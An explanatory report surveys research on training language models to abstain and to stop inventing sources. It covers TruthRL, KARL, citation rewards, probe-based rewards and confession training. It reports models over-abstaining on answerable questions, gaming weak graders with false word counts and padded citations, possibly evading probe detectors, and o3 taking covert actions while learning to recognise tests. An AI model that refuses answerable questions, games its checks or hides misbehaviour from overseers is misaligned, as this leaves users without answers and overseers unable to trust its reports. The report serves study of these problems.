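A developer has to decide which questions a model should answer with "I don't know", and the choice depends on what that model knows. A method called R-Tuning checks this before training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a version of R-Tuning in which a model answered each training question 256 times. If every answer was wrong, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know", then trained the model to imitate the revised data. For a made-up accreditor, a developer could skip the 256 attempts, because every description of it is wrong.

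R-Tuning reduces errors, but it can also make a model abstain on questions it used to answer correctly, including types that were not part of the training. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, tried it on Llama 3.1-8B, using questions that people had typed into Google. Wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 18.4%, and right answers fell from 38.7% to 24.8%. On multiple-choice science questions, which were not part of the training, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 10.3%, and the model abstained on nearly all the rest. Wei and colleagues saw the same effect on school arithmetic problems, where accuracy dropped from 83.0% to 2.4%.

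Adding unanswerable questions to the training is just as hard to control. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained search agents this way. These are models that run several searches before they answer. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, one agent abstained on 52.2% of the test questions and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. Another agent, first trained on 5,000 examples of good searches, abstained on only 1.8%.

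### Scoring errors and abstentions differently

Wei and colleagues' own method, TruthRL, uses graded answers instead of examples. A right answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. This is the penalty rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the confidence threshold at 0.5.

The model writes several answers to each question, and the training program compares them:

advantage = (score of this answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

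Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model answers two questions four times each. The first question is what the imaginary International Council for Turbine Lubrication requires. The model invents requirements in three answers and admits in the fourth that it can't confirm the council exists. The second question is which international standard covers batch control. The model answers correctly once, abstains once and is wrong twice. The table compares TruthRL with a simpler rule that gives −1 to everything except a right answer.

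| Question | Answer | Advantage under the simpler rule | Advantage under TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary council | Abstention | 0 | +1.73 |
| Imaginary council | Each of three inventions | 0 | −0.58 |
| Batch control | Right answer | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| Batch control | Abstention | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Batch control | Each of two wrong answers | −0.58 | −0.90 |

Under the simpler rule, all four answers about the council score −1, so the model learns nothing from them. Under TruthRL the abstention gains.

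TruthRL can also favor abstaining on questions the model sometimes answers correctly. A group's total score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero, so an abstention scores above the group's average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones.

Wei and colleagues trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on four. These are the average results for Llama 3.1-8B, with and without retrieved documents.

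| Documents? | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Simpler rule | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| No | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Simpler rule | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than 60%, both with and without documents. Compared with the untrained model, it gave more right answers with documents and almost as many without. Compared with the simpler rule, its share of right answers was 7.8 points lower with documents and 5.7 points lower without.

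On the test set that matched the training questions, raising the score for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 increased abstentions from 24.0% to 33.7% and reduced wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%. None of the four test sets is about invented institutions, so it is unclear how much TruthRL would help with those.

### Models that abstain too much

Gao and colleagues warn that fixed scores like TruthRL's can push a model into abstaining on everything. Early in training, a group of responses that contains an abstention usually contains no right answer, so the abstention scores highest. If the model then abstains every time, all the scores are equal and training can't correct it.

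Their own results with TruthRL are less extreme, but Llama and Qwen2.5-7B still abstained on most of the Google questions (53.6% and 83.0%), and Qwen's right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

KARL, their alternative, scores abstentions according to what the model can do. If any answer in the group is right, an abstention scores −1, the same as an error. If none is right, it scores +1. In the first stage of training, abstaining earns no reward on part of the data, so that the model keeps attempting answers. On the Google questions, Llama got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong under KARL, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under TruthRL. KARL produces more right answers but also more errors, so it is more a different trade-off than a clear improvement.

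Zhang and colleagues gave a search agent 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. Abstaining should earn more points on average only when the agent has less than a 5% chance of being right, but the agent abstained on 99.9% of the questions and got none right. Abstaining is easier to learn than searching, which takes many steps that can go wrong.

Their remedy first estimates *p*, the chance that an ordinary version of the agent answers a given question correctly:

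score for abstaining = 1 − *p*^γ

The exponent γ, which they call the "courage" factor, worked best at 0.2. If *p* is 0.05, abstaining scores about 0.45, far more than the 0.05 points that an attempt would earn on average. If *p* is 0.5, abstaining scores only 0.13 and the agent should answer. The break-even point is a chance of about one in four. (The full rule also adjusts the score when the agent abstains more or less often than expected.)

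With this rule, the agent that had studied example searches was right in 66.2% of the answers it gave, up from 55.9%. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

Zhang and colleagues point out that any rule of this kind would be unfair to people who ask about minority cultures and less common languages. Models tend to know less about these subjects, so they would refuse more of those questions. People who ask about a small accreditor in a poor country would presumably get more refusals too.

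In Jung and Gonen's tests, models that abstained more often on invented names also tended to abstain more often on common, real ones. But most of the models still abstained much more often on invented names than on real ones, so a model can decline to describe fake institutions without refusing to discuss well-known ones.

### Rewarding sources that exist and support the claim

A grader can also check the sources themselves. This is easiest for research agents, which collect passages before they write and cite each passage by an identifier. The reward in *DR Tulu* (2025) has two parts. The first, validity, is the share of cited identifiers that match a stored passage. For the second, a language model judges whether the cited passages support each claim, with half marks for partial support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar reward with these weights:

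citation reward = 0.6 × support + 0.4 × validity

Suppose an agent cites five passages, one of which doesn't exist, and scores 0.5 for support. If validity is measured as in *DR Tulu*, the agent's reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. Replacing the invented passage with a real one that adds no support would raise the reward to 0.70. An agent with five real citations that support nothing would still score 0.40, whereas one that cited nothing would get no validity credit. The rule therefore discourages invention but also gives a small reward for citing real, irrelevant sources.

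Some designs make it impossible for a model to invent a paper. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that should be cited at a given point in a text. The model must choose from papers that it has already retrieved and that are listed in the Semantic Scholar catalogue. Training rewards it only for choosing the paper that the original author cited, not for choosing another that would support the claim equally well.

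*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a system for writing peer reviews and replies to them, scores a text +1 if its citations exactly match its reference list and −1 otherwise. It also usually limits each text to between two and five references, which removes the incentive to pad the list.

Rewarding accurate claims is not always enough to make an agent consult its sources. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), customer-support agents trained on such a reward nearly stopped opening the company's help pages. They answered from memorised patterns instead, and hallucinations increased. The researchers added a bonus:

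bonus = 0.2 × share of the answer's claims that are supported × share of the relevant sections opened

An agent that had opened half of the relevant sections and had support for 80% of its claims would gain a bonus of 0.08. The bonus made agents open more of the relevant sections and modestly reduced hallucinations. This kind of training might help an agent like Cursor's support chatbot, which invented a company policy, if the company had written down its real policies.

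### Ways around a checker

A weak check can let a model produce more doubtful authorities. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words but ignored whether the answer was right. Citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer, while right answers fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The citations themselves probably didn't cause that drop, which happened mainly because the model wrote until it hit the length limit and often never reached its verdict.

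In a smaller sample, Sahoo and Shenk extracted 12 case names, all of which passed a format check that required only that each party's name have at least three characters. One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. Others may be garbled versions of real cases, such as *Shoe v. Washington*, which is probably *International Shoe*. The researchers didn't look the names up in a case database, so the number of invented cases is unknown.

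The model cited more when its grader credited citations without checking them. But Sahoo and Shenk didn't train a second copy with a grader that looked up each case, so the result doesn't show that the lack of checking made the model invent more cases.

Stricter checks have gaps too. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) audited a reward that reliably caught invented identifiers but could sometimes be satisfied by a real passage the agent had never retrieved. This happened in only 18 of 58,368 recorded training attempts.

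A model can also replace an invented thing with a real one without saying so. Jung and Gonen describe models that, when asked about "deathinducing excitation", a made-up term, explained the real "death-inducing signaling complex" instead. A checker that looked up the terms in those answers would find nothing wrong. Nobody had trained these models against a checker, so the substitution isn't evidence of evasion, but a model trained that way could easily start making the same kind of substitution.

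A model penalised for inventing ISO numbers could instead write vaguely that "industry standards require" an annual audit. This kind of evasion would be the hardest to catch because a checker has nothing to look up. No known study counts such phrases before and after training.

The nearest evidence comes from changing models' instructions. Naboulsi told models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%, but the models almost never abstained. They seem mostly to have answered without citing sources. That is better than inventing a reference, because readers can at least see that nothing backs the claim. If an answer vaguely appealed to standards instead, this would be harder to see.

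### Rewards from a model's internal activity

Checking claims on the web during training is expensive. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) instead uses probes, which read a model's internal activity. The team at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, tested the method on Google's Gemma 3-12B.

One probe finds the factual claims in an answer and another estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks doubtful, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and training reinforces those with high scores. The researchers trained all the probes to imitate the judgments of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. They put the cost of scoring the first 300 training steps at $3,818 with the probes and about $344,000 with Gemini.

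The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of that did not come from the model's new habits:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model inventing less in the first place | 10 |
| More careful writing after a correction appears in the answer | 35 |
| The retractions and corrections themselves | 13 |

A company that deployed the trained model without the probes would therefore get a reduction of about 10%. The 58% figure also depends on having the model write 32 versions of each correction and choosing the best. Even then, the probes caught only 56% of the hallucinations, and the model handled 42% of those badly.

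After training, the model's answers contained 63.4 factual claims on average without corrections inserted, compared with 63.6 before, so the improvement did not come from saying less. Results on standard tests hardly changed, apart from a two-point fall on one test of general knowledge.

A model trained against a detector may learn to evade it. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not alter the activity that the probes read. After training, the probes worked about equally well on the trained model's own activity. This is good evidence that the model hadn't learned to evade them, although the researchers accept that longer training might change that.

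A subtler problem is that Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results. If Gemini missed some kind of invention, the probes could learn to miss it too, and the evaluation would not catch it. The researchers checked many judgments by hand, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to admit fabrication afterwards, whereas the methods so far try to prevent it. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to report what the answer should have done, whether it did so, and where the model was unsure. A separate grader scores the report only for honesty. Admitting a fault raises the report's score and doesn't affect the answer's score.

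*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this to work. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating is then the best strategy for the answer. Even if the model could also trick the grader of its confession half the time, it would do better to confess truthfully as long as that grader accepts true confessions more than half the time. This should be easy, because the model can point to exactly what it did.

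In one experiment that supports this, OpenAI trained the model with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write false word counts beside its sentences, and the grader accepted them. The same grader scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

OpenAI also reports that, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed may be higher. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of its responses, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

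The more serious limit for invented authorities is that most of the missed confessions came from real confusion, and a model that mistakes a non-existent standard for a real one would not confess to inventing it. The method suits cases where the conversation itself contains the evidence, such as ChatGPT's false promise to escalate Allan Brooks's complaint. It might also help when a model has some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar but uses it anyway. OpenAI included hallucinations in its tests but did not test invented institutions separately.

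A model's report that everything is fine is also much harder to check than an admission of a problem. If the model admits that reference 3 is invented, the grader can look up reference 3, but to check a report of no problems, the grader has to examine the whole answer. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what the report asks about and never mention a problem that nobody asked about.

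Confessions don't make a model's answers more honest, as OpenAI acknowledges. They are useful only if somebody reads them or the product uses them to warn the user.

### Written rules on honesty

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents describing how their models should behave. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. TruthRL's scores follow the same order, except that they ignore hedging.

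Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, and it should acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant. The rule about uncertainty matters more here because a reference invented in good faith is not a lie. A model can follow that rule only to the extent that it can tell what it doesn't know.

There is some evidence that training on written rules changes behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to read and reason about a short set of rules against covert actions. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model also became better at recognising that it was being tested, which could explain part of the fall. The training also rewarded compliance, so the written rules alone may not have caused the improvement.

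No comparable experiment on invented sources is known. Researchers would need to train two copies of a model, only one of them with the passages on honesty, and count the authorities each invents. Naboulsi found that a single sentence in the prompt can halve how often models cite, but such an instruction differs from a rule learned in training months earlier.

### Search tools

A search tool gives a model real documents to cite, but the model can still misread them or answer from memory. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, documents barely changed the untrained Llama model's rate of wrong answers, from 53.1% to 54.1%, but reduced Qwen2.5-7B's from 61.4% to 46.5%. With TruthRL, Llama's errors were low whether or not it had documents, and the documents raised its right answers from 31.0% to 44.4%. Search therefore seems to supply more right answers, while abstention training seems to prevent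 guesses when search does not help.

The same weakness appears in professional products. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucinations in between 17% and 33% of answers from commercial legal research tools, even though these tools search a case database before answering. Those figures include answers that cite real cases for statements the cases do not support.

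Models with search still rely on memory. Rao and Callison-Burch found that reference details were correct 27.7 percentage points less often for recent papers than for famous ones, even though the models could search for both. When the model revised its references against official records in a separate step after the search, it introduced new errors in 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.8% when it searched and revised in a single step.

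Jung and Gonen mention two situations where search helps less. In languages other than English, a search may return too little about things that do exist, so the model abstains when it should answer. Organisations that handle sensitive information, such as hospitals, may also not allow a model to send queries to the web. A hospital could still give its model a local copy of a register, such as the list of recognised accreditors, which is short enough to store and update.
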